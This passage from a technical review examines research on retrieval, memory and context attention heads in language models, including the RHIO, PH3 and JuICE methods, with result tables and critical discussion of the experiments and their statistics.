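Ma and colleagues also looked at how the heads they identified find the answer. In Llama, these heads behave like induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. If the question contains "France", such a head attends to the words that follow "France" in the text. This is a good way to find the sentence that names the capital, but it doesn't check whether the sentence is correct. It also works poorly for chains of evidence. When the answer depended on five linked statements, the heads found the first but never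 all five.

### Training on the damaged model's answers

Huang, Feng and colleagues used the masked model to generate bad examples, rather than going on to strengthen the retrieval heads. When they sorted its mistakes by hand, the pattern resembled that of the model's natural mistakes. In both sets, the most common mistakes were answers that were partly supported and partly made up.

Their method, RHIO, starts by masking 100 retrieval heads and collecting 5,677 unfaithful answers. It then fine-tunes the intact model on these and on faithful answers written by Llama-3.1-70B. Each training answer begins with a special token that labels it as faithful or unfaithful, so the model learns to produce either kind on request. When answering a real question, RHIO runs the model with both labels and combines the resulting token scores:

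$$(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{faithful}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{unfaithful}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

This favours tokens that are more likely under the faithful label than under the unfaithful one.

Averaged over five datasets, faithfulness rose from 73.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4% for the 7B model, and from 74.4% to 83.8% for the 13B model. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, scored 82.3%. Huang, Feng and colleagues report relative gains of 12.84% and 12.59%, which are both 9.4 percentage points. Training accounts for most of the gain (7.1 and 6.0 points) and the combined scoring for the rest. Unfaithful answers made by swapping names or relations in good answers helped only slightly, which supports the view that the masked model's mistakes are realistic.

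The results on answer quality were mixed. On ELI5-WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long explanations, the 7B model's answers covered 42.1% of the points in the human answers, down from 47.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. But human raters found the 13B model's answers more complete than before. Every question came with passages that contained enough information to answer it, so the experiments don't show how RHIO behaves when the passages are wrong or irrelevant.

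RHIO is the clearest example so far of a practical benefit from finding retrieval heads. The benefit came from fine-tuning the whole model on better negative examples, and the final model has all its heads at normal strength, so RHIO is not evidence that editing the heads makes answers more faithful.

### Heads that change from token to token

The methods above produce one fixed list of heads per model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead recorded which heads were copying at each token, using the same two conditions as the retrieval score. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at each token on average, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some point. Many of the copying heads changed from one token to the next.

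Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads at each step with the 20 heads that score highest on average. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they lengthened the fixed list to 100 heads, which they take as evidence that even a longer list misses most of the active heads. This seems mistaken, because with about 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't be much above 0.13 even if the list contains every active head. The same arithmetic suggests that the top 20 usually included eight or nine of the 13. A fixed list of moderate length is therefore a good guide to which heads may copy, but it doesn't reliably show which ones are copying at a given step.

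Masking the heads that were active at each step reduced accuracy on the needle test far more than masking an equal number from the fixed list. This comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because the experimenters chose them after seeing which token the model was about to copy. When they masked some of the active heads, several heads from the fixed top 20 began copying, but accuracy still fell to zero by the time 20 active heads were masked. The way the experimenters chose the heads explains this result less easily.

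Following the active heads helped some models but not all. One test used five heads to select which parts of a text the model could see before it answered a question that required combining several facts. Llama-3.1-8B gave exact-match answers 45.6% of the time when the heads were predicted again at each step, compared with 39.8% when the same five were used throughout. Three other models gained less than two points, and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did worse with the changing heads (38.4% compared with 42.8%).

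Multiplying a fixed set of heads by a constant will therefore also strengthen heads that are doing something else at the time.

### Circuits for passage answers and memorised answers

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the circuit a model uses to answer from a passage, meaning all the components it needs, including feed-forward layers. They ran the model once on a normal prompt and once on a corrupted prompt about something else. They then copied the output of one component from the corrupted run into the normal one. If the probability of the original answer fell sharply, the component mattered. Jin and colleagues use a closely related technique, path patching, to choose which heads to prune.

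The experiment used two sets of passages. In the first, a plausible false answer replaced the true one (for example, New York instead of Seattle as the location of the Space Needle), and the model answered from the passage. In the second, an unrelated token such as a dash replaced the true answer, so the model answered from memory.

When Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B answered from the passage, replacing the output of about ten attention heads reduced the answer's probability to almost zero. Answering from memory depended on more than 30 heads and relied more on feed-forward layers. The two circuits shared few components. When Basu and colleagues disabled the passage circuit, accuracy dropped sharply on NQ-Swap, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the circuit was not specific to the made-up passages used to find it.

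The difference in size helps explain the CounterFact failure. If memorised answers come from many heads and feed-forward layers, no single memory head is likely to control more than one kind of fact.

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) produces a similar map of attention heads by tracing the model's answer back to parts of the prompt. It separates parametric heads, which hold facts about the entities in a question, from in-context heads. Some in-context heads process the instruction, and others retrieve the relevant information from the passage. A head that favours the passage's answer may therefore be processing an instruction such as "answer using the document" rather than copying "Rome". Editing these two kinds of head would probably have different effects.

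*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) traces hallucinated answers in retrieval-augmented generation to two problems that occur together. The copying heads fail to keep or pass on information from the retrieved text, and certain feed-forward layers add too much from parametric memory to the residual stream. Strengthening the copying heads would address only the first problem.

### Does strengthening a needed head help?

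If faithfulness falls when a head is masked, it won't necessarily rise when the head is strengthened. Masking compares a factor of 0 with a factor of 1, so it doesn't test factors above 1. A model may need a head but already get all the benefit the head can provide at a factor of 1.

Whether strengthening a retrieval head helps depends on where the head is attending when the model makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues examined failures of the unmasked model on the needle test. In some, the retrieval heads attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model copied irrelevant material. In others, they attended mostly to the first token of the input, as heads tend to do when they find nothing to copy. Multiplying a head's output doesn't change where it attends, so in the first case it would increase the influence of the wrong words, and in the second it would amplify a signal with almost no information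 in it.

A model can also answer from memory even when a head attends closely to the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues identified such a head in each model, and strengthening this head could plausibly help in these cases. They tested a similar change by raising attention to the passage's answer in the most important attention layers, and the model switched from its memory to the passage 92% of the time.

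That is the best evidence here that strengthening can work, but it has two weaknesses. The experimenters knew where the answer was and raised attention on exactly those tokens, which nobody can do for a new question. Also, the "answers" in these passages were the unrelated tokens, such as a dash in place of a city, so the edit made the model repeat them where it had previously given a sensible answer from memory.

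In a more realistic approach, they used the single head's attention to select part of the passage and added that text to the prompt, without changing the model's internal activity. This improved accuracy by up to 9% over ordinary prompting and context-aware decoding. If this works so well, a method that strengthens heads should have to outperform it.

Only Yu, Merullo and Pavlick directly compare strengthening context heads with weakening memory heads. In Pythia-1.4b, on questions about capitals, reversing a memory head gained about 60 points and strengthening a context head gained about 12. The only other models in which they edited heads, Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL, are also small. These results can't establish which edit works better in general, but they give some reason to try weakening memory heads first.

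None of the methods for finding heads depends on whether the passage is true. The needles were arbitrary sentences, the capitals were false by design, and the heads in *HeadMem* find text by matching words from the question. A head selected this way should copy "Rome" as readily as "Paris", so strengthening it would make the model follow both true and false passages more often. A proper test would change the heads' strength on new questions, with true, false and irrelevant passages, and compare the results with those of the same change to random heads.

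## Switching heads off: the PH3 method and its test on open-domain questions

Jin and colleagues were the first to report that switching off attention heads improves answers to open-domain questions. Their method, PH3 (short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing"), scores each head by how it affects the model's choice between the passage's answer and the memorised one. It then sets the outputs of the lowest-scoring few per cent to zero. PH3 had very large effects on prompts containing a deliberately false capital city, but a much smaller effect on 1,000 Natural Questions items, where part of the reported gain came from a prompt.

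### Following the answer to the last token

Before pruning anything, Jin and colleagues ran six experiments to find where in a model the two answers come into conflict. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models, and kept only the countries whose capital the model could name without help. Each prompt stated a false capital and then asked for the capital, as in the France/Rome example.

The first two experiments located the layers that matter for the model's answer. Zeroing five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time sharply changed the answer's probability in early layers but had little or no effect in late ones. Zeroing attention had its largest effect at the last token, in the middle and late layers. The researchers then read each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs at the last token as though they were the model's final output, and checked whether the top word matched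 the model's actual answer. Attention outputs matched far more often than feed-forward outputs, mostly in the second half of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

In the third experiment, they blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The model needed the question's relation ("capital of") first and its subject ("France") slightly later. After that, the effect of blocking depended on which answer the model was about to give. When it was about to answer Paris, blocking "Rome" in the passage made Paris more likely, but blocking "France" in the passage made Paris less likely. The model was apparently using the passage's mention of France to recall Paris, so a false passage can help a model recall the true answer.

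The fourth experiment put two sentences before the question, one giving Paris and one giving Rome. GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer 97.6% of the time, though the true sentence comes first in the prompt template, which may have contributed to the high figure. The model no longer recalled Paris from "France" but copied it from the true sentence. Retrieved passages often disagree, and if models handle them the same way, weakening recall would do little to stop a memorised answer that one of the passages repeats.

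The last two experiments examined individual heads. Jin and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's loss was to each head's output, once with the memorised answer as the target and once with the passage's answer, and subtracted one sensitivity from the other. They called the top 5% of heads for the memorised answer memory heads and the top 5% for the passage's answer context heads (60 each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200), and compared both groups with a random 5%. The memory heads' outputs pointed mainly to the memorised answer, and the context heads' outputs mainly to the passage's answer. They concluded that the conflict arises in the later layers, where the model adds these outputs together.

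### Scoring a head in three runs

A sensitivity score of this kind has a weakness, which is that the gradient for one head also reflects what the other heads are doing. For PH3 itself, Jin and colleagues therefore switched to path patching, which they took from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), *Interpretability in the Wild*, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. To score a head for its effect on the passage's answer, they run the model three times:

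1. Run it on the normal prompt, in which the passage gives Rome as the capital of France, and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with a placeholder for an unknown word where "Rome" was, and record the output of every head again.
3. Run it on the normal prompt once more, with every head's output fixed at its value from the first run, except for the head under test. That head gets its output from the second run.

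The third run must be repeated for every head, so GPT-2 XL needs 1,200 of these runs per prompt. Wang and colleagues explain that holding the other heads fixed prevents the tested head from influencing the answer through them.

The score is the amount by which Rome's lead over Paris shrinks when the head loses sight of "Rome":

$$S_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(P_x(\text{Rome}) - P_x(\text{Paris})\big) - \big(P_{x,h}(\text{Rome}) - P_{x,h}(\text{Paris})\big)\Big]$$

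Here $P_x$ is a probability in the first run, $P_{x,h}$ is the same probability in the third run with head $h$ patched, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts.

In an example with invented numbers, the model's first run gives Rome a probability of 0.50 and Paris 0.30, so Rome leads by 0.20. With head A patched, Rome falls to 0.35 and Paris rises to 0.40, so Rome's lead becomes −0.05. Head A scores 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. PH3 keeps it because it increased Rome's lead. With head B patched, Rome rises to 0.58 and Paris falls to 0.24, so Rome's lead becomes 0.34. Head B scores 0.20 − 0.34 = −0.14. It is a candidate for pruning because it reduced Rome's lead.

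PH3 makes the model follow passages by ranking all the heads by $S_c$ and zeroing the lowest $k$ per cent. It uses a second score, $S_m$, to make the model follow memory. The corrupted prompt for $S_m$ keeps "Rome" and replaces both mentions of France with the placeholder, and the formula swaps Rome and Paris. Someone has to choose between the two settings in advance, and the same heads then stay off for every question.

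The formula doesn't guarantee that the passage-following setting removes memory heads, although later papers, including those that retested PH3, describe it that way. Suppose a head reads "France" and writes "Paris", whatever city the passage names. The corrupted prompt still contains "France", so the head's output hardly changes and its $S_c$ is close to zero, even though it is a memory head. A head gets a strongly negative score if it suppresses "Rome" more when the prompt contains "Rome" than when it contains the placeholder. Some memory heads may behave like that, but a head could also do so without storing any facts about capitals.

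The choice of placeholder matters too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared path patching with a cruder method that adds random noise to the input, using a small version of GPT-2 on a task where the next word should be a number. Two heads looked important under noise, but patching in a different number showed that they only made the model more likely to write a number and had no effect on which number it chose. An unknown-word placeholder is closer to the noise than to a different number, so PH3 may give high scores to heads that respond to any city name. A third city in the corrupted prompt would have been a stricter test.

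The score also measures a different change from the one the edit makes. It is calculated by replacing one head's output with a plausible alternative while all the other heads stay fixed, whereas the edit sets dozens of outputs to zero at once and lets the outputs of heads in later layers change in response. A good score is therefore a reason to try pruning a head, but the effect of pruning the whole set has to be measured separately.

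### Results on planted capitals

Jin and colleagues tested PH3 on eight open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, and two each from the OPT, Pythia and LLaMA2 families. They used 200 development items to choose the pruning rate from six values between 1% and 15%. A rate of 5% usually worked very well, which means switching off 60 heads in GPT-2 XL and 80 in LLaMA2-13B.

They compared PH3 with three alternatives. The first was a prompt that told the model which source to use and which to ignore, and the second was context-aware decoding (CAD), which can only push a model towards the passage. The third was pruning heads as in PH3, but choosing them by the gradient-based score. The table gives averages over the eight models on the World Capital dataset, where every passage names a false capital.

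| Method | Memorised answers when the aim was memory | Passage answers when the aim was the passage |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Prompt | 20.8% | 85.3% |
| CAD | – | 77.7% |
| Pruning by gradient score | 72.1% | 55.5% |
| PH3 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| PH3 and prompt | – | 98.4% |

Jin and colleagues highlight the rises of 44.0 and 38.5 points. The pruning was the same, so path patching clearly chose better heads than the gradient score did. PH3's most distinctive result is in the memory column, because asking these models to ignore the passage made them follow it more. The instruction probably failed because most of the models were never trained to follow instructions. The newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested responded strongly to a similar instruction.

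In the passage column, PH3 beats the prompt by only 3.5 points on average. It does better on five models and worse on three, including GPT-2 XL, where PH3 reaches 68.9% and the prompt 87.5%. The two work well together, which suggests that they act in somewhat different ways.

All these passages were false, and the models had learned the right answers. So when PH3 made the models rely more on the passages, the share of true answers fell from 49.7% to 7.8%. The experiment was designed to produce this drop, but it also shows how much harm the edit would do if the retrieved text were wrong in this simple way.

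### How well the heads transfer

The researchers scored heads only on World Capital, then pruned the same heads for tests on four other datasets. Three covered other relations: a place's official language, the country a city is in, and the continent a country is on. For the fourth, GPT-3.5 had rewritten the one-sentence false statements about capitals as short documents. The table again gives the average share of answers that followed the passage.

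| Dataset | No edit | Prompt | PH3 | PH3 and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, in documents | 39.6% | 54.2% | 69.2% | 80.6% |
| Official language | 72.7% | 84.9% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Country | 62.5% | 82.0% | 87.6% | 95.6% |
| Continent | 71.5% | 85.9% | 79.5% | 92.8% |

PH3 had its largest advantage over the prompt on the documents, which are the closest of the four to real retrieved text. Much of that advantage came from the LLaMA2 models. LLaMA2-7B followed the documents 4.0% of the time without an edit and 2.2% with the prompt, but 73.4% with PH3. PH3 did not help Pythia-12B, whose rate fell from 35.4% to 33.3%, while the prompt raised it to 62.0%.

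On continents, PH3 did worse than the prompt. (One of the published prompt results, for Pythia-6.9B, must be a misprint, because its two shares add up to 107%. Correcting it would lower the prompt's average by about a point at most.) The worst case was OPT-1.3B, where pruning cut the share of answers that followed the passage from 80.8% to 44.1%. Only 1.6% came from memory, so the result would have looked like a success on a memorisation ratio, even though more than half of the answers matched neither source.

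Transfer towards memory was also weaker than the result on capitals. The share of memorised answers rose from 27% to 71% for official languages, from 37% to 55% for countries, and from 28% to 55% for continents.

Jin and colleagues conclude that PH3 finds "universal memory and context heads", which seems too strong because all of their relations are about geography. The memory head that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found in Pythia-1.4b also mostly promoted geographic words. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tried a wider range of subjects in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* and found that heads chosen using facts about capitals worked for official languages but not for company headquarters.

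### The test on Natural Questions

Jin and colleagues ran the open-domain test on three of the eight models, using 1,000 Natural Questions items. Each item came with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant, and they scored the responses with Recall. The last column below shows the average change from the unedited model.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
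| No edit | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 | – |
| Prompt | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 | +2.4 |
| CAD | 44.5 | 55.0 | 50.2 | −0.7 |
| Pruning by gradient score | 45.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 | −0.2 |
| PH3, 1% of heads | 47.1 | 57.5 | 53.5 | +2.1 |
| PH3, 3% of heads | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 | +4.8 |
| PH3, 3% of heads, and prompt | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | +6.2 |
| PH3, 5% of heads | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 | +2.6 |

PH3 alone raised Recall by an average of 4.8 points (6.6, 3.8 and 4.0), and the prompt alone raised it by 2.4 (2.0, 2.6 and 2.7). Together they raised it by 6.2 (8.4, 4.8 and 5.3). In their preprint of February 2024, Jin and colleagues credit PH3 with this combined gain, which they report as an average improvement of 6.2%.

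PH3 adds an average of 3.7 points over prompting alone: 6.4 for GPT-2 XL, 2.2 for GPT-J and 2.6 for OPT-2.7B. This is the more useful comparison because anyone deciding whether to edit a model can write a prompt first.

With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because every method answered the same questions. If an edit changed the result on 150 of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. On that assumption, PH3's gains over the unedited models are probably real for all three. Its lead over the prompt alone is convincing only for GPT-2 XL, at 4.6 points. Its leads of 1.2 and 1.3 points for the other two models could easily be due to chance.

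PH3 also needs a well-chosen pruning rate. On average, it did slightly worse than the prompt at 1% and only slightly better at 5%. In GPT-2 XL, the best setting switches off 36 heads, and switching off 24 more loses nearly half the gain. The 5% rate that usually worked on capitals is therefore too high for these questions, and an operator would have to retune it for each use.

Of the two other methods in the table, pruning heads by the gradient score left Recall almost unchanged, so the improvement doesn't come from removing just any heads. CAD had moved the models strongly towards planted falsehoods, from 50.3% to 77.7%, but it slightly lowered Recall here. Making a model more likely to accept a false capital evidently doesn't ensure that it uses five passages better when one of them is right.

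### Why Recall rose

Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to more faithful use of the passages, which Recall alone can't establish. There is some reason to doubt that weaker memory is the main cause. If it were, one would expect the models that PH3 moved furthest towards the passage on capitals to gain the most on Natural Questions. Instead, GPT-2 XL moved the least on capitals and gained the most in Recall:

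| Model | Gain in passage answers on capitals | Gain in Recall on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28.1 | 6.6 |
| GPT-J | 36.8 | 3.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 38.0 | 4.0 |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the pruning rates probably differed between the two tests. But GPT-2 XL is the smallest and oldest of the three, with 1.5 billion parameters, and likely has the least stored knowledge to suppress. Its errors may come more from failing to find the answer among five passages, or failing to write a usable reply, than from relying on stored knowledge.

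The form of the replies could affect Recall too. When Yu, Merullo and Pavlick reversed a memory head, the model also began to repeat the prompt's sentence far more often. If pruning has a similar effect, a model that would otherwise have given a short, wrong answer could get full Recall by copying a whole sentence from the gold passage. Reporting the average response length would have helped to settle this.

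PH3 did less well in a later retest. Hagström and colleagues ran it on Natural Questions with one gold passage per question and checked the single token that the model predicted. GPT-2 XL, which had gained the most in the original test, scored 42.4% with the edit and 43.0% without it. Pythia-6.9B improved from 52.7% to 55.9%, but PH3 tended to make models worse when the passages were irrelevant. If pruning helped GPT-2 XL rely on a good passage over its memory, it should have helped with a single gold passage. The original gain may instead come from choosing better among several passages, or from the way Recall scores longer replies.

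### The questions left out of the test

Jin and colleagues made sure that every question had a relevant passage, which removed the cases in which the retriever fails. Some of the other four passages were probably distractors, so the models had to cope with irrelevant text, but the right answer was always available to copy. The test did not cover what a pruned model does when all five passages are irrelevant or when one is false. The researchers list irrelevant information in the passages as a subject for future work.

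As a rough calculation, suppose the retriever finds a gold passage for 70% of questions. PH3's 4.8-point gain then shrinks to 3.4 points over all questions, before counting any effect on the other 30%, which the model can answer correctly only from memory. The original RAG system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. If a pruned model with similar knowledge lost all of these answers, it would lose 3.5 points over all questions, enough to cancel the gain. The real loss would probably be smaller, since pruning 3% of heads is unlikely to erase everything the model remembers.

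False passages could do more damage because they can affect questions the model would otherwise get right. The capitals experiment gives a rough idea of how much damage short, blunt falsehoods can do, though it used a higher pruning rate.

The results are also weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and OPT-2.7B from 2022. The study used its newest models, the LLaMA2 models, only in the controlled tests. Even with a relevant passage in the prompt, the unedited models reached only 45.6% to 54.8% Recall, which left plenty of room for improvement. A model that already answers well from short passages makes fewer errors for pruning to correct, and the prompt that pruning would have to outperform is likely to work better.

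### What else the pruned heads do

Hagström and colleagues rate PH3 as needing many resources to set up but few to run. The more serious drawback may be that the model loses some of its abilities.

Jin and colleagues warn that the pruned heads may have other functions, such as tracking how distant parts of a text relate, and that removing them may damage the model's original abilities. They did not measure this damage, and suggest seeking subtler interventions. The OPT-1.3B result on continents shows that the damage can be large even on a task very similar to the one used to choose the heads.

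Li and colleagues later retested PH3 on NQ-Swap and also measured one of its side effects. They pruned heads to favour memory, then asked factual questions with no conflicting passage. Accuracy for Gemma, a small Google model, fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, averaged over six subjects. On questions about who wrote a book, it fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy changed much less for two Llama models, falling from 82.5% to 80.6% for Llama-2 and rising from 78.7% to 80.7% for Llama-3. The damage evidently depends on the model, so anyone who prunes heads would need to check ordinary questions too, including ones on subjects unrelated to those used to find the heads.

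## Heads that serve both memory and passage, and the two-pass JuICE method

PH3 chooses heads on one-sentence falsehoods and then keeps the same heads off for every question. This only works if a head has the same effect whatever text comes before the question, and Li and colleagues found that it often doesn't. In the small model they studied most closely, some of the most influential heads switched between favoring memory and favoring the passage when the false sentence was expanded into a paragraph. They designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to handle this. On NQ-Swap, it beat every other method they tried on three models, mostly by small margins, and lost to context-aware decoding (CAD) by large margins on three others.

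### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma questions about capitals that it could answer correctly without a passage. They asked each question with no passage, with one false sentence, and with a false paragraph. The paragraph names the wrong city and describes it at some length as the centre of the country's politics and culture. The researchers zeroed one head at a time and recorded how the probabilities of the correct answer and the passage's answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most favoured the passage's answer when the passage was a single sentence.

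| Head removed | Sentence: passage's answer | Sentence: memorised answer | Paragraph: passage's answer | Paragraph: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these four "context heads", after the effect of removing them. Jin and colleagues, who name heads by what the heads promote, would call them memory heads. For two of the four, removal has opposite effects in different contexts. For example, removing head 3 in layer 9 makes the model more likely to repeat a false sentence but less likely to repeat a false paragraph. Pruning this head because doing so improved faithfulness to single sentences would make answers less faithful to paragraphs, which are much closer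 to what a retriever returns.

Some of the evidence for changing roles may only reflect general damage to the model. Li and colleagues also removed whole attention and feed-forward layers, and removing almost any of them made the memorised answer less likely when there was no passage and more likely when there was a false paragraph. General damage would produce the same pattern, because the memorised answer starts out very likely in the first case and very unlikely in the second. The result for single heads is harder to explain this way, because two of the heads still made the passage's answer more likely when the passage was a paragraph. However, that result covers only four heads, one model and one kind of fact.

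Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found mixed heads in a different kind of conflict, between training texts that contradicted each other about the same subject. They trained four models on such texts, then asked about the disputed fact with no passage in the prompt. They listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two competing answers, then removed from each list the heads that supported both. On average, only 5 to 11 of the 30 remained for real-world subjects, and 7 to 14 for invented people.

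This overlap could also come from heads that promote a type of answer rather than draw on both memory and the passage. The competing answers are usually of the same type, such as two universities, and a head that promotes university names in general would support both. Editing such a head would still be a poor way to favour one source over the other.

### Edits that work against each other

Li and colleagues next looked for heads that made the memorised answer more likely when removed, this time with false paragraphs. They ranked the heads on a few examples and removed the best ones together on the remaining examples:

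| Heads removed | Probability of the memorised answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing any one of the ten heads alone had helped, but removing the other seven after the first three lost almost half of the gain. This could explain why PH3's results depend so much on the pruning rate, since it removes dozens of heads at once.

Their explanation is that removing a head in layer 8, for example, changes the input to the heads in layer 9, so a head that normally favours Rome may then favour Paris. General damage to the model could also explain part of the drop, since removing ten heads may shift probability to words that are neither answer.

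Earlier, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer is removed, another compensates, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that many heads in later layers are partly replaceable in this way. Such compensation would make ten edits achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't easily explain why ten achieve less than three.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found a similar problem when they edited sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state into many thousands of more specific signals, called features. In some layers of Gemma-2-9B, strengthening a single well-chosen feature changed more unfaithful answers than strengthening all the features that an earlier method had selected.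 They attribute this to weak, redundant features that add noise. That explanation is simpler than heads changing roles, and it might apply to heads too.

Fouilhé and colleagues conclude from Li and colleagues' work that editing a single head may not steer a model reliably. Given the finding about combinations, editing many heads isn't automatically safer.

### A two-layer model of the conflict

To show how one head could serve both memory and passage, Li and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. The model has two tasks, factual recall and copying. In factual recall, the text contains a subject, such as "France", and ends with a query, such as "capital", and the model must produce the stored answer, "Paris". In copying, the query appears twice, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. If the text contains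 "capital Rome" and ends with "capital", the correct continuation is "Rome".

Two heads are enough both to copy an answer from the passage and to recall one from memory. The first head marks each token with the token before it, so "Rome" is marked as coming after "capital". At the final "capital", the second head attends at the same time to tokens with that mark and to subjects for which it stores an answer. It copies any marked token it attends to, and for a subject it outputs the stored answer.

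A conflict arises when the text contains both. Let $s_c$ be how strongly the second head's query matches the token to copy, and $s_m$ how strongly it matches the subject. Let $w_c$ and $w_m$ be how strongly the head writes the corresponding answers. The softmax turns the match strengths into exponentials, so the two answers get the scores

$$\text{Rome: } \frac{w_c\,e^{s_c}}{Z} \qquad\qquad \text{Paris: } \frac{w_m\,e^{s_m}}{Z}$$

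where $Z$ is the same total for both. The model answers Paris if $w_m e^{s_m} > w_c e^{s_c}$, and Rome otherwise. These strengths come from training. Li and colleagues point out that this fits the finding of Yu, Merullo and Pavlick that models are more likely to stick to facts that were common in their training text.

Some invented numbers show why removing both heads fails. Take a text of 12 tokens with $s_c = 3$, $s_m = 2$ and both writing strengths equal to 1:

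| Edit | Score for Rome | Score for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Remove the first head | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract both heads' original outputs | −0.48 | 0.20 |

In the unedited model, both heads make the answer "Rome" more likely, so a method that scores them one at a time would mark both for removal. But without the first head, the model's representation of "Rome" no longer includes the information that the word followed "capital". The second head then attends mostly to "France" and becomes a memory head. Removing it as well loses the memorised answer and leaves the model guessing.

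The last row shows what JuICE does. It subtracts the output that the second head produced in the original run, when the head favoured Rome. The head's new output, which favours Paris, stays in the sum.

The example makes the mechanism clear, but it is limited as a theory of real models. It has only one head per layer, so the second head must do both jobs, while a large model could use separate heads for each. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce the mixed head, but their proof assumes a simplified form of attention and a first layer that already works perfectly. The example also doesn't show that two runs are necessary, since removing only the first head would have been enough, as the second row of the table shows.

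### How JuICE works

JuICE first chooses the heads and then, for each question, runs the model twice. The heads are chosen as follows:

1. Take a handful of examples, four in the main experiments, and include several types of conflict. When the aim is to restore memory, the types are no passage, a false sentence and a false paragraph.
2. For each head, add a multiple $\alpha$ of its output to itself and measure how much more likely the wanted answer becomes. Try several positive values of $\alpha$, which strengthen the head, and separately several negative ones, which weaken or reverse it.
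3. Sum the changes for each type of conflict, which gives head $h$ the score

$$S_t(h) = \sum_{x}\sum_{\alpha}\big[P(y \mid x,\ h \to h+\alpha h) - P(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $t$ is the type of conflict, $x$ runs over the examples and $y$ is the wanted answer.

4. Drop every head with a negative score on any type. Add up the scores of the rest and keep the best: five heads in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones, for strengthening and weakening alike.

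Step 4 deals with heads that favour the memorised answer in some contexts and the passage in others. It should rule out head 3 in layer 9 as a head to weaken, because removing that head makes the memorised answer more likely when the passage is a false paragraph but less likely when it is a false sentence.

When a question arrives, the model processes it once without any edit and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, each chosen head's output becomes

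$$h^{(2)} + \beta\,h^{(1)}$$

where $h^{(1)}$ is the saved output and $h^{(2)}$ is what the head produces in the second run, after edits to earlier heads have changed its input. One value of $\beta$ applies to the heads to strengthen and another to the heads to weaken. The researchers picked both on validation data, so the method needs more labelled examples than the four used for finding heads.

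Li and colleagues compare JuICE with a one-pass variant, JuNE ("Just Run Once"), which chooses heads by the same procedure but adds $\beta h^{(2)}$ instead. The two methods are identical at the first edited head. At later heads, JuNE amplifies the head's current output, even if its effect is now the opposite of what it was when the researchers scored the head. JuICE adds a term in the head's original direction, though the head's own output can still change.

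Running the model twice takes more time and memory. Li and colleagues expect the saved outputs to slow the model only slightly. That seems optimistic, because a full second run roughly doubles the computation. CAD has a similar overhead because it runs the model with and without the passage. PH3 and prompting need only one run.

Results from Pham and colleagues give some independent support for picking consistent heads. They used JuICE to switch a model from one memorised fact to the competing one, first with the top 30 heads and then with only those that supported a single answer. On real-world subjects, the success rate rose from 57% to 73% for Llama-3.2-1B, from 68% to 87% for OPT-2.7B, and from 48% to 56% for Qwen3-4B. It stayed at 78% for GPT-2 XL.

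### Making models follow the passage

The main test for this direction is NQ-Swap, scored by exact match with the planted answer. Li and colleagues ran PH3 twice, once with its usual 200 examples for choosing heads and once with the four that JuICE uses. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Gemma | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Olmo | Phi-2 | StableLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.7 | 24.5 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 24.8 | 10.4 |
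| Prompt | 40.9 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
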